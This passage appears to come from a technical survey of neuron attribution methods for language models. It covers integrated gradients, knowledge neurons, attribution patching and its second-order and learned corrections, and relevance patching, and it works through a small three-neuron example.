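Researchers approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the right total, and using more points if they don't. In the saturated example, 20 points give 0.9 and 300 give 0.993. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) describes a refinement that takes most of its points from the part of the path where the model's decision changes.

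Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for inputs such as pixels and words. Researchers can score neurons by treating their activations as inputs to the rest of the network, but they must then choose a new baseline and decide which activations to vary.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied integrated gradients to the feed-forward neurons of BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. The version they studied has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a blank, let $\bar n_u$ be neuron $u$'s activation at the blank and $P(n)$ the probability of "Dublin" when the researcher sets that activation to $n$. With zero as the baseline and 20 points, the score is

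$$\text{Attr}(u) = \bar n_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar n_u)}{\partial n_u}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar n_u}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar n_u)}{\partial n_u}$$

To get from scores to a short list of neurons for one fact, Dai and colleagues:

1. Wrote the fact as several differently worded prompts, using an average of 8.63 templates for each type of fact.
2. Scored the neurons on each prompt and kept those that reached at least 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt.
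3. Kept only the neurons that passed on more than a set share of the prompts. This share started at 70%, and they moved it in steps of 5 points until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to the wording or grammar of one prompt, since these ought to differ between paraphrases. But it can't remove a neuron that promotes city names in general, because the answer to every paraphrase of the question about Ireland is a city.

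The procedure kept an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. This average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because Dai and colleagues tuned the procedure to return between 2 and 5. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with the activation itself as the score.

| | Knowledge neurons | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
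| Neurons shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The last two rows are proportional changes, so a fall of 29% would take a probability of 0.20 to about 0.14. The effects are clear, but activation size is a weak baseline, since Yu and Ananiadou later found it to be among the worst static scores. The test with zeros also nearly repeats the selection, because the formula's score for a single neuron equals the fall in probability from setting it to zero. Doubling is the more informative test because it takes the neurons to activations that the scoring did not cover.

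Dai and colleagues also tested the knowledge neurons on sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 in sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out. It was 0.019 in sentences that mentioned the subject and had a random word blanked out, and −0.018 in unrelated text. This suggests the neurons respond to more than the templates. However, the missing word also differed between the groups, so a neuron that helps predict cities would show the same pattern without responding to Ireland in particular.

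Dai and colleagues then ran two small editing experiments. To change a fact, they took the value vectors of about four knowledge neurons, subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new one's. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the new one, but most random neurons are probably close to inactive on any given prompt, so their value vectors would hardly matter. To try to erase a whole type of fact, they set the value vectors of 20 neurons to zero. When they targeted places of birth, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) on those facts roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other types of fact rose by 1.1%. In the other three attempts, perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the targeted type and by 4% to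 10% on other types.

Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, so they could not have found a site like the one Meng and colleagues located at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL.

### Versions for generative models

BERT fills in a missing word using the whole sentence, whereas most current models write text from left to right. *Darkness Visible* applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one layer of a language model and found that it selected much the same neurons each time. Eight neurons were among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. Under the formula, removing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The rise suggests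 that the ranking included negative scores, or that the neurons' effects changed sign in combination.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) changed the baseline. Its method, architecture-adapted multilingual integrated gradients (AMIG), replaces one word of the prompt at a time, using a mask token in models like BERT and an end-of-sequence marker in generative models. The path starts at the neuron's activation on this altered prompt, and the method adds up the scores over all words. The idea comes from sequential integrated gradients, which *Knowledge Localization* (2024) also uses to find knowledge neurons.

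To evaluate AMIG, Chen, Cao and colleagues suppressed or amplified the selected neurons and divided the change in the target fact's probability by the change in the probability of a random fact of another type. They then added the ratios for suppression and amplification. If the neurons affected unrelated facts as much as the target, the sum would be 2.

| | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG |
|---|---|---|
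| Multilingual BERT, English | 3.94 | 4.04 |
| Multilingual GPT, English | 5.21 | 5.60 |
| Multilingual BERT, Chinese | 5.58 | 10.29 |
| Multilingual GPT, Chinese | 5.44 | 7.86 |

The gains in English are small enough to be noise, and the table has no error bars. The gains in Chinese are much larger, but the table doesn't show whether the ratio rose because the target changed more or because the unrelated fact changed less. Chen, Cao and colleagues also left out facts with extremely large changes, which can strongly affect a ratio of averages. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) nonetheless chose AMIG after comparing the precision reported in several papers.

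Both methods need a single-token answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, work around this limit by making each question multiple-choice, so the model only has to produce the letter of the correct option. They use three prompt templates and shuffle the options to avoid selecting neurons associated with a particular letter. Their main model, Llama-2-7B, has gated layers whose activation is the product of two factors, and they vary only the linear factor, from zero to its actual value.

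Their method, query-relevant neuron cluster attribution (QRNCA), then reduces the weight of neurons that score highly on many questions. If $C$ is the set of questions and $c_u$ the number of them on which neuron $u$ passes the threshold, the final score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{Attr}(u) \times \log \frac{|C|}{c_u + 1}$$

With 552 questions, a neuron that passes for only one question gets about 3.3 times the weight of a neuron that passes for 100. The method also discards any neuron that passes for more than 30% of the questions. Many of these "common neurons" promote punctuation, words such as "and", or the option letters. On average, 12 to 17 neurons per question remain.

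Chen, Dejl and Toni tested the method on 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. The table shows how many times larger the effect of each question's neurons was on that question than on unrelated ones.

| Method | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA, keeping common neurons | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
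| Dai and colleagues' method | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

On the language questions, QRNCA's ratio is six times that of the older method when the neurons are doubled. But doubling QRNCA's neurons changed whether the model answered correctly in 16.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the older method, so most of the improvement seems to come from affecting other questions less. The difference in effect is larger on the school subjects, where zeroing QRNCA's neurons changed the outcome in 18.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the older method.

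The filter addresses the problem in *Darkness Visible*, where the same neurons kept appearing, by defining a neuron's relevance as how specific it is to the question. A neuron that the model needs for every question, including this one, gets a low score or none, so the final list does not include everything the answer depends on.

### What counts as an absent neuron

Integrated gradients measures how the output changes as activations move from a baseline to their actual values, so changing the baseline can change how neurons rank. Suppose the answer's score is the sum of two activations, $n_1 = 3.2$ and $n_2 = 1$. On prompts about other countries, the first neuron has an activation of 3 and the second is inactive. With a baseline of zero, the neurons' attributions are 3.2 and 1, so the first ranks higher. With the activations from the other prompts as the baseline, the attributions are 0.2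 and 1, so the second ranks higher. Both rankings are valid, but the first compares each neuron's activation with zero, while the second compares it with the neuron's activation on prompts about other countries. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses a baseline of the second kind to search for neurons that help a model tell true statements from false ones.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a zero embedding as the baseline for text, even though no real word has one, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that left-to-right models never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The paper's own model learned to fill in masked words, so its mask token does represent missing information. The objection concerns input tokens, including the end-of-sequence marker that AMIG places in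 the middle of a sentence. It is weaker against a baseline that sets a neuron's activation to zero, because zero is a common activation in many networks, though the neuron may rarely be at zero on prompts of this kind.

### Moving neurons together or one at a time

In Dai and colleagues' formula, one neuron's activation changes along the path while the other neurons in its layer keep their original values. Their running time suggests that their program did not do this. Scoring 36,864 neurons at 20 points on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, yet they report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Changing all the neurons in a layer together would take only 2,160 calculations, which fits that time much better.

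The difference matters when neurons interact. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, the baseline is zero, and the answer's score is 1. That score might require both neurons to be active, or only at least one of them.

| The answer's score | Scores when the neurons move together | Scores when each moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both: $n_1 n_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Needs either: $n_1 + n_2 - n_1 n_2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |

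Moving the neurons together satisfies completeness, since the scores add up to 1 in both rows. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets one read each score as a portion of the change in output. But the scores are the same in both rows, although removing one neuron destroys the answer in the first case and does nothing in the second. Portions that add up correctly can therefore still fail to show how the network combines the neurons. Moving each neuron alone does distinguish the two cases, but the scores then add up to 2 and 0, so they can no longer be read as portions of the total change.

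This may explain an odd finding by Chen, Cao and colleagues. Among the neurons AMIG selected, they found pairs in which suppressing either neuron hardly changed the answer's probability, but suppressing both lowered it substantially. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons. A fully redundant neuron receives a share of the credit when the method varies neurons' activations together. If the method had varied each neuron alone, a redundant one would have scored about zero and probably not been selected.

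One can also vary the prompt instead of the neurons. Conductance follows the path from a baseline input to the actual one and counts only the part of the gradient that passes through a given neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes it as arguably the most principled option.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with a set of axioms. Among methods that follow a single path, it is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. But they acknowledge that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and give different results. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, the straight path gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path. Raising $x_1$ before $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_2$, and the opposite order gives it all to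 $x_1$, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also points out that every proof of the straight path's uniqueness fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

Another axiom behind integrated gradients requires that two networks which compute the same function receive the same scores, however they are built. This makes sense for inputs, but neurons are part of how a network is built, so the axiom can't help decide which of two internal arrangements a network actually has.

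### What the impossibility theorems mean for neurons

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a feature's score reveals how the output would respond to a small change from the feature's present value. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions. If the baseline lies outside the neighborhood of interest and the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, no test of this response based on the score alone can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

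Their theorems concern input features, but three functions of one activation show why the problem carries over to neurons. Each function equals 0 when the activation is 0 and 1 when the activation is 2, so integrated gradients gives the neuron a score of 1 in all three cases.

| How the answer's score depends on the activation | Slope at 2 | Score if the activation doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.5 | 2 |
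| Rises to 1 at an activation of 1, then stays flat | 0 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at an activation of 1, then falls steadily | −1 | −1 |

A high score therefore doesn't imply that amplifying a neuron will make the answer more likely, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing the neuron's activation would have no effect on the answer. The plain gradient failed in the saturated example, but it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change in activation.

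The scores can still be useful for predicting ablations, despite the theorem. In all three functions, setting the activation to zero lowers the output by exactly 1, which matches the score. Trained networks may also behave better than the theorem's worst case. When Dai and colleagues doubled the activations of their knowledge neurons, the answer's probability rose by 31% on average, which would be surprising if the scores carried no information about the effect of increasing activations.

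Some evidence suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could be used to determine if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing in almost all cases. A baseline of zeros generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum, and they saw no way to know beforehand which to choose. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on the images.

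They propose defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model many times at the values that matter. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For neurons, this means rerunning the model with the activations set to other values, which is practical only for a few candidates.

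## Gradient estimates of interventions and how wrong they are

Patching each of Llama-7B's feed-forward neurons at every position of a five-token prompt would take about 1.8 million forward passes, one per patch. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda described a shortcut he had worked on at the AI company Anthropic, which uses gradients to estimate the results of all the patches at once.

### A first-order estimate of a patch

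Suppose that a component has activation $a$ in the run that receives the patch and $a + \delta$ in the run that supplies it. Let $M(a)$ be the output of interest, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

A Taylor expansion writes $M(a+\delta)$ as $M(a)$, plus the gradient times $\delta$, plus terms in higher powers of $\delta$. Attribution patching drops the higher powers:

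$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

For a single neuron, the gradient estimate is the change in activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. If a neuron's activation is 0.2 on the Italy prompt and 1.5 on the France prompt, and the derivative in the Italy run is 0.4, then patching the France activation into the Italy run should raise the lead of "Paris" by 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52.

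The researcher needs one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, and one backward pass through the run that receives the patch. The backward pass gives the derivative for every neuron at every position, so each score then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. When the replacement activation is zero, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. Syed, Rager and Conmy use the same estimate in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* to score the connections between components, then remove the least important ones to find a circuit.

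The estimate depends on which run receives the patch. Copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run instead requires the gradient from the France run. The estimates for the two directions can differ for the same reason that restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results.

A gradient estimate is a reasonable approximation if the output responds almost linearly to the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this is true of most patching effects measured in logits.

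### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that lead attribution patching to overlook components that matter. One is saturated attention. For example, if a head divides its attention between "France" and one other token, and its attention score for "France" is higher by 8, the softmax gives "France" a weight of 0.9997. A patch that changes the difference from 8 to −2 lowers the weight to 0.12. But the slope of the softmax at 8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching, which extrapolates from that slope, predicts a fall of 0.003, about 260 times too small. Any neuron that matters because it directs this head's attention will get an attribution score near zero.

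The other failure occurs when effects cancel. Suppose a patch directly raises the lead of "Paris" by 3, and a later head responds by lowering it by 2.4, for a total effect of 0.6. If the tangent estimates the head's response as −3, that estimate is off by only a quarter, but the estimated total effect is zero. Self-repair makes such opposing responses common.

The improved method, AtP\*, applies the attention softmax to the changed scores to get the new attention weights. This is a small calculation that doesn't require rerunning the network. AtP\* also leaves out parts of the gradient so that opposing effects don't cancel, a step called GradDrop. In the example, leaving out the path through the later head would give a score of 3. That is a poor estimate of the actual effect, 0.6, but it keeps the component on the list of candidates.

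The repairs seem to help attention heads more than neurons. Zhang and Wang found no official implementation of AtP\*, so they wrote their own from the paper's description and tested it on Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers. The error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads. For feed-forward neurons it fell only from 35.2% to 33.8%, a change within the margin of error.

### Splitting the error

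Zhang and Wang's own approach keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion. They split the error of attribution patching into a second-order term and a remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. For a single neuron, it is one number, the rate at which the slope changes. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most proportional to the cube of the patch's size if the second derivatives don't change too abruptly between the original and patched activations.

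The second-order term makes a large difference for head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names in the name-completion task. Patching gives this head an effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. Adding the second-order term of 0.230 raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

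The remaining error is 0.361. Zhang and Wang describe the second-order term as the dominant part of the error, but for this head the remainder was larger than that term. The case is also unusual because the correction barely changed the overall agreement between the two rankings (the rank correlation was 0.568 before and 0.567 after).

To judge whether an estimate is trustworthy without patching, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate:

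$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

For L4H11 this reliability score is 0.230/0.174, or 1.32. Higher scores mean lower reliability, and this one is far above the recommended threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of those flags were false alarms.

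### Computing the correction

The full Hessian would be very large, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. The program computes the gradient, multiplies it by $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number. The result is the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, and multiplying it by $\delta$ gives the second-order term. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

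Computing the reliability score includes computing the correction, so correcting the estimate then takes almost no extra computation. The score is therefore mainly useful for choosing which components need a finer correction or a real patch.

Zhang and Wang also describe processing all components in one calculation, which makes the method practical for larger models. But each component's result then includes its interactions with the others. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons' activations, $n_1 n_2$. The output is linear in each activation separately, so attribution patching is exact for a patch to either one and the correction should be zero. The joint calculation still adds $\frac{1}{2}\delta_1\delta_2$ to both estimates.

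When a patch is large, one second-order step can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and applies the second-order estimate to each, which shrinks the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. Five steps need ten backward passes, the same number as integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Factual recall is among the worst cases

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with real patches on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest patching effects, then divided the average by the range of the true effects. The table gives the results for name completion and factual recall.

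| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
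| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on names in GPT-2 and Llama, but less than a quarter of the error on facts in every model. In Llama, it lowers the error on facts only from 53.2% to 48.7%. After five steps, the error is at least 32% on every factual test and no more than 23.3% on any other. The estimates are therefore least accurate on the kind of task a researcher would use to find the heads that help produce a factual answer such as "Paris".

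The prompts may partly explain the difference. For names, Zhang and Wang swapped the two people in the sentence, whereas for facts they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. But they also used random tokens for a task about comparing years, where the errors were smaller in all but one model.

Curvature may not explain all of the factual error either. When integrated gradients varies one head at a time, its score should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on names in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with ten steps to 18.5% with 35. On facts, the errors of integrated gradients and the five-step correction were also within half a percentage point of each other in all three models where both were run. This suggests that the gradient methods calculate something slightly different from what the reference patches measure. If so, the factual figures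 overstate how badly the tangent performs.

Some of the paper's general claims are stronger than this table supports. According to the text, the one-step correction cuts the error on the top five components by 72–90% for attention heads, but only one of the 14 combinations shows a cut that large. The reduction is 34% for names in GPT-2 and 5% for facts in Llama, and for names in Pythia-410M the error more than doubles. The 72–90% range matches a different calculation in the appendix, the median over all heads, most of which have small effects.

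### Measuring neurons after their activation function

For single neurons, the error of attribution patching depends on whether a researcher patches the input to the neuron's activation function, $k_u \cdot x$, or its output, the activation $n_u$. Both patches have the same true effect, because the input determines the output. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the median error was 35.4% for the inputs and 6.2% for the outputs.

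The neuron's own activation function must account for most of that difference, since everything after it is identical. This conflicts with Zhang and Wang's main conclusion that the error comes from the later network and not from curvature at the patched component. Writing $z$ for the input, $n = g(z)$ for the activation and $M$ for the output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M''(n)\,g'(z)^2 + M'(n)\,g''(z)$$

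The second term contains the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $M'(n)$, which converts a change in activation into a change in output. Zhang and Wang tested a local correction of $\frac{1}{2}g''(z)\delta^2$ and got errors above 750%. Their correction leaves out $M'(n)$, so it would fail even if all the curvature were local.

Attribution patching is already fairly accurate for activations, which is encouraging for a search over neurons. A correction reduced its error by only 2% in Pythia-2.8B and 7% in Pythia-410M, and Zhang and Wang recommend using the method without one for activations. But these figures are medians over a random sample of neurons, and the few neurons with large effects could have much larger errors.

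### Replacing gradients with propagation rules

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output score backwards and divides it among the components that contributed to it:

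$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \rho \cdot \delta$$

In practice, the program runs an ordinary backward pass with a few changes.

| Part of the network | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Treats the scale as a constant |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Activation functions such as Swish | Treats the fraction of the input that passes through as a constant |
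| Product of two activations in a gated layer | Halves the gradient |

The halving prevents double counting. For a product $ab$, the gradient times the activation is $ab$ for each factor, so without halving, the two attributions would sum to twice the actual output.

The rule for activation functions replaces the tangent with a straight line through zero. Swish, for example, multiplies its input by a fraction between 0 and 1. At an input of −1.28, the fraction is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. This is the curve's lowest point, so the gradient is zero. Setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28, which the rule predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts no change. Setting the input to 2 would raise the output by 2.04, but the rule predicts 0.71 and the gradient still predicts no change. The rule is exact at this step only when the input is replaced with zero.

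Treating attention weights as constants avoids the saturated slope, but it omits a neuron's effect on where a head attends. The query score omits this effect too.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patches on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. A high correlation shows that the estimated effects follow the right pattern, but they could all still be too large or too small by a constant factor.

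They cite Nanda's explanation that attribution patching fails in the residual stream because its activations are large and normalization is nonlinear. But normalization seems to account for little of the overall error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Khara and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 models with a small loss in performance, and attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate. RelP's advantage therefore probably also depends on its other rules.

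### Circuits of about 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons to study subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They scored every feed-forward neuron on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains, after subtracting the difference left when all the neurons are set to their averages.

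Faithfulness on new sentences was nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, where the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. Removing only those neurons eliminated almost all of the behaviour. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and selected less effective neurons. The attention heads kept working normally throughout, so these neurons are not enough to produce the behaviour by themselves.

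Circuit size depended heavily on the choice of unit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behaviour in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Earlier work generally scored the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output vector instead of its hidden units. In Llama, circuits of output coordinates were about 100 times larger than those of hidden units. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on the hidden units but not on the output coordinates.

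They then traced a factual question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 by hand because their automatically generated descriptions were meaningful. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Multipliers this extreme can take neurons outside their normal range, and the researchers chose one separately for each group, so the test is better evidence that the groups can control the answer than of how much each normally contributes.

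One test multiplied the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 by values from 0 to 2 only. For most of the 50 questions of this type, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The effect appeared for many different states, so the neuron evidently helps turn states into capitals in general.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

The corrections described so far calculate the error from the model's derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure it instead. Their method, GUIDED-AP, relies on the finding that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. For each layer, it works as follows:

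1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Draw a small sample that covers the whole range from low to high estimates, and patch each neuron in it.
3. Find the median error in the sample and add it to the estimates of the neurons that remain unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of a budget of 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates, and use the measured effects for those.

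In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error was 17–26% lower than when the researchers used the same running time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The largest reduction was on factual recall. When they recalculated the reference effects with higher numerical precision, the reductions shrank to 10–23%, so rounding had contributed to some of them.

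The sample has to include neurons with small estimates. When the researchers used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

GUIDED-AP mostly improves the estimates of neurons with small effects. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so someone who only wants a short list gains little from the correction.

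The method can also use each component's typical error on earlier prompts to correct its average effect on new ones. For attention heads on factual recall, this lowered the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models, without any patching on the new prompts. The Hessian correction worked much less well on facts, perhaps partly because measured errors include discrepancies from every source, not only curvature. However, the correction from earlier prompts raised the error by 52% for name completion in one of the two models. On those earlier prompts, Zhang and colleagues had patched heads where their estimates were large, and they think this made the measured errors unrepresentative.

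### Screening by gradient, confirming by intervention

*AtP* proposes attribution patching as a filter before activation patching. Researchers commonly use it this way, scoring every component with gradients and then patching the best candidates individually and as a group.

The number of candidates that need confirming depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B they would have to patch, starting with the largest estimates, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. The number was 32 for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for name completion and 5,664 for factual recall, which is about 40% of the layer. Finding only the few strongest neurons requires patching far fewer.

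Saturation and cancellation can make the ranking miss important neurons, and patching the top candidates won't recover them. Kramár and colleagues therefore provide a way to bound the probability that important neurons remain undetected.

A simple check is to patch a random sample of the rejected neurons. If none of 300 sampled neurons has a large effect, one can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rejected neurons do. In Llama-7B, the method could still miss up to about 3,500 important neurons.

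## The three kinds of score on one small network

A network of three neurons is small enough to compute every score by hand, and it already makes the scores disagree. Suppose that neuron B responds to "France", neuron A reads B and promotes "Paris", and neuron C is a backup that promotes "Paris" only when A is weak:

$$A = \max(0,\ 2B - 1), \qquad C = \max(0,\ 2 - A), \qquad \text{logit of "Paris"} = A + C$$

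On the France prompt, B's activation is 2. A's is therefore 3, C's is 0 (since 2 − 3 is negative), and the logit is 3. A is a value neuron and B is a query neuron.

| Score on the France prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution to the logit | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when the neuron alone is set to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 |

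### What each number means

The direct contributions show what produced the logit in this run. A contributed all 3 points, and the contributions add up to the logit. But they would mislead someone who wants to delete the fact by removing A, because with A at zero, C rises to 2 and the logit falls only from 3 to 2. They would also mislead someone looking for everything the answer depends on, because B scores zero even though A would be inactive without it.

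The ablation effects correctly predict what happens when one neuron fails. Setting B to zero also sets A to zero and activates C, so the logit again falls to 2. Someone trying to explain the original run could easily misread these numbers as showing that A supplies only a third of the logit. Adding the effects of A and B would count the loss of the same pathway twice.

Ablating A and C together lowers the logit by 3, although their separate effects are 1 and 0. C supplies the remaining 2 when A is missing. Self-repair in real models hides the importance of components in the same way, though it is also usually incomplete.

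The gradient accurately predicts the effect of small changes. Raising B from 2 to 2.1 raises A from 3 to 3.2 and the logit by 0.2, which matches the derivative of 2. Multiplying that derivative by B's activation gives 4, which is more than the whole logit. The product overstates the effect of removing B because A cannot fall below zero, which would limit the loss to 3 even without a backup, and because C restores 2 of those 3 points.

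C scores zero in every row of the table. The derivative of the logit with respect to C is 1, so C could affect the answer, but multiplying by its activation of zero hides this. B's query score for activating A is its activation times the weight that connects them, 2 × 2 = 4, so B, which direct contributions miss, gets a high query score. A's query score for C is 3 × (−1) = −3, which shows that A keeps C inactive. But a researcher would only calculate that number after choosing to explain C, and nothing in the table suggests choosing it.

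### Adding a corrupted prompt

Now suppose a corrupted prompt gives B an activation of 1. Then A is 1, C is 1, and the logit is 2. The next table shows the effect of patching each neuron in both directions, along with the estimate from attribution patching.

| Neuron | Restoring: actual change | Restoring: estimate | Corrupting: actual change | Corrupting: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
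| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Restoring A raises it by 2 and lowers C by 1, for a net gain of 1. But C is active in the corrupted run, so a very small increase in A causes an equal decrease in C. The slope is therefore zero, and attribution patching predicts that restoring A will have no effect. The same is true of B. A researcher who used these estimates as a filter would discard both neurons on the pathway and keep only the backup.

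The estimates from the original run are twice the actual effects of A and B, because C is inactive there and the gradient leaves out its response. That error would do little harm in a filter, because both neurons would still rank highly. Blocking the gradient through C in the corrupted run would also keep A on the list. Its estimate would then be +2, the direct effect of restoring A while C stays at 1.

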